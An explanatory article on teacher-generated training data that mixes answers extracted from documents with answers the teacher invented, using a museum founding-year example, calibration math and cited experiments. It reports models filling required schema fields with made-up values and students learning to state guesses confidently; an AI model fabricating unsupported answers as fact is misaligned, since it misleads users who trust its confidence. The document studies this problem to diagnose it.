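# How mixing extracted and invented answers in teacher-generated training data affects student models

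## How extracted and invented answers come to share one label

Knowledge distillation is the practice of training one model on the output of another. The model that produces the output is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Among language models the practice spread quickly because it is cheap. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), an early case from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, began with 175 examples written by people. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, and the Stanford team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on them. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.)

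Alpaca's teacher answered from memory. Many later dataset builders give the teacher a document, hoping for more accurate answers. When the document does not contain the answer, the teacher often supplies one anyway, and the dataset stores it in the same field as answers copied from the text. It is unclear what a student trained on this mixture learns about the difference between a sourced claim and a guess. No known experiment varies the share of invented answers under one label and then measures the student's confidence separately on each kind, so most of the evidence is indirect.

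### From document to training record

A distilled dataset is training data with answers written by a teacher model. To make one from documents, a builder puts each document into a prompt with a question or instruction and saves the teacher's answer. The builder then trains the student on the saved answers. *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for producing training data in the humanities and social sciences, explains that the document supplies facts the teacher would otherwise have to make up, which is the usual reason for including it. The method assumes that the document contains the facts needed to follow the instruction.

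The student can learn from the teacher in two ways. In hard-label distillation, also called sequence-level distillation, it trains on the teacher's text. For input $x$ and teacher answer $y$, training lowers the loss $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the probability the student gives to that answer. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is then $-\sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\log q(v \mid x)$, where $p(v \mid c)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ given its own input $c$.

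The difference between soft and hard labels matters when the teacher guesses. If the source text includes "founded in 1974", the teacher will put nearly all its probability on 1974. If the text gives no date, the teacher may spread its probability over dozens of years. Soft labels preserve that spread, while hard labels keep only one year. Developers who use the teacher through a commercial service often get only its text output, so hard labels are more common.

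### One thousand museums

Suppose someone wants a dataset about small museums. A teacher model reads 1,000 web pages, one per museum, and fills in a "founding year" field for each. On 700 pages, the year is given and the teacher copies it. The other 300 pages don't give the year, so the teacher invents a plausible one and puts it in the same field. Here is one record of each kind.

| | Clock museum | Lace museum |
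|---|---|---|
| Page the teacher read | "Volunteers founded the museum in 1974, in a former bakery." | "We welcome visitors from April to October. Entry is free." |
| Question | What is the museum's founding year? | What is the museum's founding year? |
| Saved answer | `founding_year: 1974` | `founding_year: 1968` |
| Where the year came from | The page | The teacher's memory, or a guess |
| Record of that origin in the dataset | None | None |

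The clock museum's year is an extracted answer, one that the source document states or directly implies. The lace museum's year is an invented answer, one that the source does not support. A statement's provenance is its origin, whether a document, memory or a guess. The builder could have recorded provenance with a provenance tag, a marker in the training text showing where an answer came from, but this dataset has no such tags.

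### Why teachers fill gaps

Often the request leaves no room for reporting a missing answer. Builders who want uniform data ask for output that follows a schema, a list of named fields with a type for each. OpenAI's guide to this feature, *Structured Outputs*, tells developers to mark every field as required. To permit a blank, a developer has to add "null", the empty value, as an allowed type. The guide also warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can lead to hallucinations. So a builder who allows only a whole number for the founding year has, probably without noticing, kept the model from reporting that the year is missing from 300 pages.

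Some prompts explicitly require filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot fill. In free-text fields, the model must enter a hash sign, which is easy to recognize later as filler. In fields with a fixed list of values and no stated default, it must enter the first value on the list. For example, if the list for a "museum type" field began with "art", the model would have to label every museum whose type it couldn't determine as an art museum.

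To test how much of the invention comes from the form itself, Usman (2026, *PhantomFill*) gave thirteen models the same unanswerable question and changed only the answer format. In one test, models were given a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and were asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill a required field. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time under required fields.

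That last figure overstates the support for the theory that forms cause invention. All nine open-weight models in the test (models whose parameters anyone can download) already invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of prose trials, so the form could add little. GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence for the theory. The experiment also shows that a "no evidence" option does little to prevent invention in many models. When every field included one, the nine open models still invented in 60% to 100% of trials, whereas GPT-5.5 never did.

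The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. In a second test, Usman gave the models support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, in all 20 trials, but never made up a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A founding year is more like the mood, because a four-digit answer leaves no room for a caveat.

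An invented answer can use text that appears in the source. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) ran eight open-weight models on 558 real documents and asked for lists of items, such as the requests in an email. When a document held fewer items than the schema's stated minimum, 55.4% of lists exceeded the true count, compared with 34.5% when the schema stated no minimum. Most of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off listed as a request. About half passed a check that each entry occurs in the source. A museum record would contain the same kind of error if it gave 1891 as the founding year based on a page that says "our building dates from 1891". A builder who filters the dataset by searching each page for the year would keep this invented answer because 1891 appears on the page.

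An "N/A" option only partly helped Barali and Paudel's models, cutting padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0% where the software enforced the minimum. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses a more thorough prompt for reading hospital discharge notes, which tells the model to look for relevant text first and to answer "not_documented" if it finds none. A similar prompt for the museums might get the teacher to leave all 300 missing years blank, though the experiments above suggest that some teachers would still supply them.

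The choice of teacher may matter as much as the prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about things the documents did not contain, including fields missing from a particular document, as in the lace museum example. At the shortest document length, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding stated facts (91% and 90% correct), but when the information was absent, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5%. A builder who tested them only on questions the documents answered would miss this difference. The median model invented an answer about a quarter of the time when the information was absent. These rates combine missing fields with questions about things that do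 not exist, and Roig works for a vendor, Kamiwaza AI, but scoring is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between two models that find stated facts about equally well.

Basing each question on what the document says is an easy way to avoid most of the trouble. For *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini-high write questions that a given Wikipedia article answers. They checked the results by hand and found errors in 77 of 3,600 question-answer pairs (2.14%). When someone instead writes the questions beforehand and asks the same ones of every document, as the museum builder does, many questions will have no answer in the document.

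These studies measured models doing extraction, and none of them trained a student. They are relevant to distilled datasets because a dataset builder sends a model the same sort of request and keeps its responses.

### A documented case

WebInstruct, a public dataset, mixes copied and model-written text in the same field. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it in *MAmmoTH2* to improve mathematical and scientific reasoning. They gathered 18 million web documents likely to contain exercises and had a language model, Qwen-72B, extract the question-answer pairs. The model could return nothing, and did so for about 70% of the documents. This left about 5 million pairs, many of which gave an answer without explaining how to reach it. Qwen-72B and Mixtral, another open model, then tidied the pairs and added the missing steps. The finished dataset has 10 million pairs, and student models train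 on the questions and answers without the web pages.

Yue and colleagues describe WebInstruct as "purely mined from the Web", but a model added some of the text in the second pass. Where a page gave only a final answer, the answer is extracted and the model wrote the explanation, and nothing in the text shows which part is which. The team had annotators compare 50 refined pairs with the originals, and they found that refinement had improved 78% and introduced hallucinations into 10%. That 10% is only five pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, but at 10% the full dataset would contain a million pairs with introduced hallucinations.

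WebInstruct is only partly comparable to the museum case. Most of what the models added to WebInstruct is reasoning towards an answer that the page supplied. A reader can check that reasoning step by step, which isn't possible with a made-up founding year.

### Unsupported and false are different faults

The annotators' 10% also leaves out invented answers that are correct. The annotators would have passed an accurate explanation that the model wrote itself, even though nothing in the source page supports it. The word "hallucination" is used for both incorrect answers and unsupported ones. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use it for incorrect "facts" that a model states with high confidence. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extraction, applies it to any value in a field that the source leaves empty. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know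 About Generative AI* (2026) covers both senses with "incorrect or unsupported".

From here on, "hallucination" has that broad sense, and an "invented" answer is one the source doesn't support, whether or not it is true. For example, if a teacher reads a page of Louvre ticket prices and gives 1793 as the museum's opening year, the answer is correct but invented, because the page doesn't give the year. An extracted answer can also be false, for instance if the clock museum's volunteers have misremembered their own history.

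The two faults also need different checks. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a checker can test a summary against its source alone, but needs a known true answer to test a response to an open question. A builder can therefore find invented years by rereading the 1,000 pages, but needs outside research on each museum to find false ones.

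An answer that seems to come from a document may also come from the teacher's memory, since the teacher may already know the year that the page gives. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tests for this by having the teacher answer each question once with the document and once from memory. A second model grades both attempts against a list of criteria. A question stays in the dataset only if the teacher meets at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, with a difference of at least 40 percentage points. Of the generated samples, 32.5% failed. Those failures include both questions the document could not answer and questions the teacher could answer unaided, but the figure suggests how often a dataset builder who skips the test would be wrong to assume that an answer depended on the document.

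### What the student gets to see

Students trained on the same dataset can face different tasks. A source-visible student receives the page with the question, so its inputs for the two museum records differ because one page contains a founding year and the other does not. The lace museum's record is an example of answering with a year when the page has none.

A source-withheld student receives only the question, although the teacher saw the page. WebInstruct produces students of this type. The page is privileged context, which is information the teacher has when it produces the training signal but the student lacks in use. Without the page, both records look the same, each a museum's name followed by a year.

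A source-visible student can use contextual knowledge, which it reads in its prompt, while a source-withheld student must use parametric knowledge, which it recalls from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Ignoring the source is therefore a possible error only for the source-visible student, and a source-withheld student can go wrong only in what it recalls and how much it relies on that. Because of this difference, an experiment on one kind of student is weak evidence about the other.

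### Measuring whether confidence fits

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and its rate of being right. The confidence may be stated ("I am 70% sure") or implied by the probability that the model gives to its answer. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Three measures recur in the literature:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With half the answers at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and half at 60% for both, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.
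- The Brier score is the mean of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better.
- The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. A model with a mean confidence of 85% that is right 70% of the time has a gap of +15 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on both sourced answers and guesses. For example, suppose a model gives 200 answers, each at 80% confidence. It learned 100 of them from sourced statements and gets 98 right. The other 100 rest on guesses, and 62 are right. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are right, so the ECE and the overconfidence gap are both zero. Yet the model is underconfident by 18 points on the sourced answers and overconfident by 18 points on the guesses. A user who acts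 on every answer at 80% confidence will trust the guesses too much and can't identify them from the model's confidence.

The Brier score does reflect the loss, but only when models are compared. The model above scores 0.160. One that gave 98% to the sourced answers and 62% to the guesses would score about 0.128, also with an ECE of zero. To see the fault directly, an evaluator has to compute the measures separately for extracted and invented answers, which requires a column the museum dataset lacks, recording which answers are which.

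## Theory: what a student can learn when origin is not marked

Suppose a model learns by imitating an expert who knows things it does not. The expert rarely looks anything up, so the model learns to look things up just as rarely, although it needs to far more often. Where the expert relied on a fact that the model lacks, the model has to guess it. It then continues as confidently as the expert did, because in every example it trained on, the writer had the fact. This argument applies directly to a source-withheld student, whose teacher read a page that the student never sees.

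An identity from probability theory makes the argument exact. Let $x$ be the text the expert writes and $h$ the information that only the expert has. Then

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of each possible piece of hidden information, and $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the expert writes $x$ after seeing $h$. A student that matches the expert's text perfectly draws its answers from $P(x)$. The right-hand side describes an equivalent process, which picks a value of $h$ at random from $P(h)$ and then writes what an expert who had observed it would write. The student's output is the same as if it followed these two steps, whether or not it does so internally. When asked about an unfamiliar museum, the student in effect picks one of the pages that such a museum might have, and writes "The museum opened in 1974" in the words the teacher used after reading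 the date.

The output doesn't show that the model guessed. The same thing happens when the expert has more skill rather than more information. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the expert it imitates will use a calculator too rarely, even if both see the same problem. Conversely, a model with more knowledge than the expert can request help it doesn't need.

The argument implies that having the teacher leave the 300 missing years blank would not fix the museum dataset for a source-withheld student. The student would learn to leave about 30% of years blank, but the blanks would depend on what the teacher's pages omit rather than on what the student doesn't know. It would sometimes leave the year blank for a museum whose year it knows well, and supply a year for one it knows nothing about.

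### How one guess becomes a premise

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can treat its own guess as evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, correctly gives each box a 50% chance. If the model then picks box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with 100% probability, because opening a box always led to the prize in the records. The true chance is still 50%.

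The mathematical remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions. A choice made without information about where the prize is gives no evidence of its location, so the probability should stay at one half after the choice. Ordinary text generation does not make this correction, because a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whether they came from a user or from the model itself. A student that has guessed 1968 for the lace museum can then write that the museum celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2018, as readily as if the date had been in its prompt.

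### The best possible student in the museum example

We can calculate the harm from not marking origin for the 1,000 museums. Suppose that 98% of the 700 copied years are right, with the rest wrong because of mistakes in the pages, and that 10% of the 300 invented years are right by chance. The dataset then has 686 + 30 = 716 correct years, an accuracy of 71.6%.

Suppose a student reproduces these answers and has to attach a confidence to each, but cannot tell the copied ones from the invented ones. If it gives every answer the same confidence, it gets the lowest Brier score by using the overall accuracy, 0.716.

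| | Copied years | Invented years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 10% | 71.6% |
| Confidence, origin unknown | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Error in that confidence | 26.4 points too low | 61.6 points too high | None on average |
| Brier score, origin unknown | 0.089 | 0.469 | 0.203 |
| Brier score, origin known | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.041 |

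The student's overall calibration is perfect only while the mix stays the same. Suppose the student moves on to new museums, of which only 30% have a page that states the year, and its answers of each kind are as accurate as before. Its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 10% = 36.4%, but its confidence stays at 71.6%, so it is overconfident by 35.2 points. A student that could tell the two kinds apart would still report 98% confidence for museums whose page states the year and 10% for the rest, so its average confidence would fall to 36.4% without retraining.

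Even 71.6% is a generous assumption, because the student would need feedback on which years are right to arrive at it, and the dataset contains none. A student that memorized all 1,000 records would give nearly 100% probability to each year. Its overconfidence gap would be about 28.4 points and its Brier score about 0.284, which is worse than the score of a student that reports 71.6% for every year.

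### Three propositions about privileged context

The museum calculation is a special case of a result in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. In the version they analyzed, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also receives context that the student doesn't, such as a correct solution.

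The question is $X$, the privileged context is $Z$, and the outcome is $R$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The probability of a right answer is $\mu(X)$ given the question alone and $\mu_T(X,Z)$ given both the question and the privileged context.

**Non-identifiability.** If the context carries information about correctness that the question does not, no function of the question alone can reproduce $\mu_T(X,Z)$. The best available prediction, measured by squared error, is $\mu(X)$, and it leaves an error that no further training can remove:

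$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\big] > 0.$$

For the museums, let $Z$ be whether the page states a year. Then $\mu_T$ is 0.98 if it does and 0.10 if it doesn't, $\mu$ is 0.716, and the leftover error is 0.7 × 0.264² + 0.3 × 0.616² = 0.163. This equals the difference, before rounding, between the two overall Brier scores in the table. The remaining 0.041 is the uncertainty left when the origin is known, because a few copied years are wrong and a few invented ones are right.

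A larger student or more records of the same sort would not change the 0.163. Only changing $X$ can reduce it, for instance by giving the student the page or a provenance tag. The best student under this proposition is still not overconfident overall, because its errors on the two kinds of answer cancel.

**Entropy collapse.** Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If four founding years are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits; if one is certain, it is zero. Averaged over cases, extra information that bears on the answer always lowers entropy. With $A$ for the answer, including its reasoning,

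$$H(A \mid X) = H(A \mid X,Z) + I(A;Z \mid X),$$

where the last term, the conditional mutual information, is the amount that the context reveals about the answer. A teacher that has read the page therefore has a more concentrated distribution, on average, than anyone working from the question alone could justify. This much is a theorem. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a student trained to match such a teacher has to become artificially sharp itself. That step depends on how training measures the mismatch between the two.

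**Optimism bias.** Developers choose privileged context that helps the teacher, such as correct solutions and good demonstrations, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student will without it. If the context helps on some questions and hurts on none, the average of $\mu_T$ exceeds the average of $\mu$, and a student that copies the teacher's confidence will be overconfident.

The proof of this last proposition is short because the conclusion nearly restates the assumption, but the assumption is realistic. The proposition also covers datasets with no invented answers. If the museum builder deletes all 300 invented records, the teacher is right about 98% of the museums that remain. If the student can get only 15% right when asked about museums without seeing their pages, a confidence of 98% would be much too high. For a source-withheld student, deleting the invented records has raised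 the misleading confidence target from 71.6% to 98%.

How much of that optimism a student learns depends on what the training text contains. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, each answer ends with a stated confidence, and the teacher's prompt typically includes a demonstration that ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The student's stated confidence rose after distillation. The museum records have no confidence field, so a student could learn only the flat tone of the answers.

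### Does the student become too certain?

Training has to measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The measure is not symmetrical. Forward KL uses the teacher's distribution as $P$ and the student's as $Q$. The penalty becomes very large when a token has substantial probability under the teacher and almost none under the student, so the student learns to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions. The penalty is then large when the student gives probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, so the student learns to avoid such tokens, even if it also neglects some that the teacher might write. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *E²-OPSD*, call the first tendency "mode covering" and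 the second "mode-seeking".

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the best student under forward KL is the arithmetic average of the teacher's distributions over all the contexts the teacher might have had. They also derive that this average has at least as much entropy as the teacher's distributions have on average. A student that cannot see the teacher's context should therefore end up less certain than its teacher, rather than collapse.

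Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, obtain the same average by splitting the loss in two. With $q_U$ for the teacher's distribution in a particular context, $\bar q$ for the average over contexts and $\pi$ for the student,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_U \| \pi)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_U \| \bar q)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \| \pi)].$$

The first term on the right equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context. It doesn't involve the student, so training can't reduce it. The second term is what the student can learn, and it reaches zero when the student matches the average. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds but the student can learn nothing, because the effects of the teacher's hidden information differ across contexts and cancel exactly when averaged. Perfect distillation then leaves the student's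 probability of success unchanged at $2^{1-T}$ on answers of length $T$, or about one in a thousand for $T = 11$.

Under reverse KL, the optimum is instead the normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, as Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*. It is computed by averaging the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, exponentiating the results, and rescaling them to sum to 1. If a token is very unlikely in even one common context, it loses most of its probability. The table applies both rules to a museum whose page the student cannot see.

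| What the possible pages would lead the teacher to predict | Teacher's top probability | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pages: 98% on 1968, 2% on 1974. The other half: the same figures swapped | 98% | 50% on each | 50% on each |
| 70% of pages: 98% on 1968, 2% on 1974. The other 30%: the same figures swapped | 98% | 69.2% on 1968 | 82.6% on 1968 |
| All pages: 50% on 1974. Half add 49% on 1968 and 1% on 1981, and half the same figures swapped | 50% | 50% on 1974 | 78.1% on 1974 |

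In the first row, the two methods agree, and the student is far less certain than the teacher. In the second row, reverse KL exaggerates the majority view. A teacher with a randomly chosen page would answer 1968 in 69.2% of cases, but the student gives that answer a probability of 82.6%. In the last row, reverse KL makes the student more certain than the teacher would be with any page. Zhang and colleagues, who use reverse KL, are therefore right that it can produce unjustified sharpness, but it doesn't always do so, and the information gap alone isn't enough to cause it.

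Training on an ordinary distilled dataset minimizes forward KL. The soft-label loss $-\sum_v p \log q$ differs from forward KL only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect, and the hard-label loss averages out to the soft-label loss over many sampled answers. So the sharpening argument doesn't apply to students trained on datasets like Alpaca or WebInstruct.

Measurements from mathematics training fit the forward-KL result, with some caveats. Liu and colleagues trained students by forward KL against a teacher that was given the solution, and found that the students' entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. Using the same kind of training on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues measured a student entropy of 0.70, compared with 0.49 when they trained only on answers that had turned out correct, where the solution gave the teacher little advantage.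 But the loss in these experiments capped each token's contribution, so it was not pure forward KL. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss, and note that this could itself make the student drift away from the teacher. The entropy figures also describe steps in a mathematical argument, which may behave differently from recalled facts.

A larger complication is that the averages above run over the various pages that might accompany one question, whereas each museum in the dataset has a single page. A student with enough capacity can memorize that the lace museum goes with 1968, and its loss on that record then falls to nearly zero. Hossain and colleagues similarly acknowledge that each problem in their data has one reference solution, so a capable enough student could infer something about the solution from the problem. *Self-Distilled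 RLVR* (2026) warns of a similar effect, called privileged information leakage, in which training pushes the student to encode spurious links between the question and the information hidden from it.

Under forward KL, a full average over contexts would leave no such push, because the gradient that Nguyen and colleagues derive depends only on the averaged teacher. But when each question comes with only one context, there is no averaging within a question, and learning the link is the easiest way to lower the loss. A source-withheld student should therefore put nearly all its probability on one year for museums it saw often enough in training to memorize, whether their years were copied or invented, and spread its probability widely over years for museums that did not appear in training.

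### Spread-out probabilities and certain sentences

A student can spread its probability over many answers and still sound sure of the one it gives. Suppose it gives 5% probability to each of twenty founding years for a museum. A user who asks once gets one year, in a sentence such as "The museum was founded in 1968." The student would state any of the other nineteen years just as confidently, because the training answers never hedged. The uncertainty shows up only as variation between answers, so a user who asks once cannot see it.

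In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). The correct date is in autumn. Each reply was just a date, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

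Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't necessarily solve this, because "Confidence: 0.95" is also text that the model learned to write. Zhang and colleagues suggest that artificially sharp token probabilities lead a model to state high confidence, but they also argue that training can lower the stated number without changing the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. If the two can change separately, a result about entropy doesn't establish what confidence a model will state, and an evaluator has to measure both.

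Privileged context can also remove hedges from the teacher's text before the student sees it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong and counted ten words that tend to signal doubt or rechecking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer when working alone and 8.8 when its prompt included a full worked solution. Much of that drop came from length, since answers averaged 13,054 tokens without the solution and 1,873 with it, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

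Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct guided answers and 800 correct unguided ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on unguided answers and 20.2% after training on guided ones. The guided answers showed how someone works when they already have the solution, which the student did not have. The result suggests that a teacher's confident tone may harm the student, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing hedges from that of shorter reasoning, and it measured accuracy rather than calibration.

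### When the student can see the page

For a source-visible student, most of the mistakes this theory predicts are no longer inevitable, because the page is in the prompt and the information that was hidden in $Z$ is now part of $X$. The irreducible 0.163 disappears, and the student can in principle be 98% confident about copied years and 10% confident about invented ones. Ortega and colleagues make the corresponding point about their boxes, that the problem largely goes away if the model's observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew.

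In this dataset, the target is a year for every page. The student can best predict it by copying the year when the page states one and otherwise producing the kind of year the teacher tends to invent. Training on all 1,000 records therefore encourages the student to detect a missing year, but only in order to switch from copying to inventing. It doesn't encourage the student to report that the year is missing, because every training answer gives a year.

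The student's probabilities may still differ between extracted and invented answers. With the clock page in its prompt, it should put nearly all its probability on 1974. With an unfamiliar page that gives no date, it should spread its probability as widely as the teacher's inventions varied. Someone with access to the probabilities could use this difference to flag likely guesses. This would fail if the teacher's inventions were predictable. For example, if the teacher always entered 1900 when it had no date, the student would learn to give 1900 with near-certainty, as it would a copied year. The flag could also miss an invention drawn from the page, like the "1891" that belonged to the building and not to the museum.

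The teacher can also cause problems by filling in correct answers from memory. For example, it might read a page of Louvre ticket prices and correctly enter 1793 as the museum's opening year, which the page doesn't give. A student that also knows the year can learn to rely on memory when the page lacks an answer, but a student that doesn't know it sees only a date that isn't on the page. According to the imitation argument, such records teach the second student to make up what it doesn't know. The experimental evidence for this prediction is mixed.

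Leaving missing years blank would help here, unlike in the source-withheld case. If the teacher had left all 300 missing years blank, the student could learn to leave the year blank when the page doesn't give it, because the page is in its input. If the teacher had left only 100 of the 300 blank, and nothing on the page showed which, a student that matched the targets would leave the year blank in about a third of such cases and invent one in the rest.

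### Errors from error-free data

Unsupported training answers are not the only source of invention. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model can be expected to make errors even if everything in its training data is true. Their proof starts from a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Generating only valid statements is at least as hard, in the sense that

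$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. On the right side, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate on the labeling task ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The fraction divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures a basic kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces answers above the probability threshold and how often such answers occur in the training distribution.

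For example, suppose a museum could have opened in any of 200 years, and the student has no information about which is right, so it gives each year a probability of 1/200. This is below the threshold of 1/199, so the student labels every year invalid. That is correct for the errors and wrong for the true statements, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. Since no year is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/199, or about 99.5%, which matches how often a random guess among 200 years is wrong.

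Standard training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model could otherwise lower its loss by scaling its high probabilities up or down together. So the errors follow from fitting the training distribution well. Kalai and colleagues add that not every system has to make errors. A program that looks answers up in a database and otherwise returns "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the distribution of ordinary text poorly.

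For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they give a more usable version of the bound. The error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. That share estimates the proportion of questions a model will meet that were missing from its training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

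The exact theorem subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. For 1,000 museums the correction is about 2.4, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. For 10 million examples, the size of WebInstruct, the correction is only about 0.04, which is small enough for the bound to be useful.

The result limits what a builder can gain by removing invented answers. Even if every remaining year were correct, a source-withheld student would have no pattern from which to work out the date for a museum it had never seen. This bound doesn't apply to a source-visible student when the page states the year, because the answer is then in the student's input. The theorem also leaves out the central feature of distillation from documents. Kalai and colleagues note that their definition of an error doesn't cover hidden context. They expect false training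 data to make matters worse, but don't treat it formally.

Their model allows training answers of "I don't know". Each question has a fixed probability of being answered in the training data, and otherwise the response is an abstention. Questions that appear once with an abstention don't count toward the lower bound, so training data with more abstentions permits a lower error rate. In the museum dataset, the probability of an answer is 100% for every museum, including the 300 whose pages gave the teacher no basis for one.

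## Experiments with unsupported statements in the training targets

Researchers have trained source-visible students, which have the document in their prompts, on dialogue replies, summaries and image descriptions that contain unsupported statements. They then counted the unsupported statements in the students' output. In most of these experiments, people wrote the training targets (the answers a student learns to reproduce), so the results apply more to unsupported text in general than to text written by teacher models. The experiments also provide little evidence about how confident the students were in what they added.

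### Dialogue replies that go beyond the source

In a grounded-dialogue dataset, one speaker receives a short text about the topic and is supposed to draw on it when replying. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked how often the writers did this in three widely used datasets: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two linguists judged 200 training replies from each, counting a reply as hallucinated if the text did not fully support it, even if it was true. They found hallucinations in more than 60% of the human-written replies in every dataset. When four crowdworkers judged 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies, the share was 74.4%.

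Most of the hallucinated replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. "I love gardening" would count as hallucinated because no encyclopedia passage supports it. An invented fact would be more like the lace museum's founding year than such a remark is. The writers also added facts, some true and some false.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset: GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model; DoHA, which handles the source text and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained with codes that describe each reply, a method related to provenance tags. The linguists judged 200 replies from each model.

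| Replies wholly or partly hallucinated | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 hallucinated more often than the people who wrote its training data, by 15 to 19 percentage points, which is too much to be chance in samples of 200. DoHA's excess of 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia could be chance. The difference in wholly unsupported replies was larger. On Wizard of Wikipedia, people wrote such replies 19.7% of the time, and more often combined sourced and unsourced material in one reply. GPT-2's replies were wholly unsupported 66.0% of the time, so it had mostly stopped using the source.

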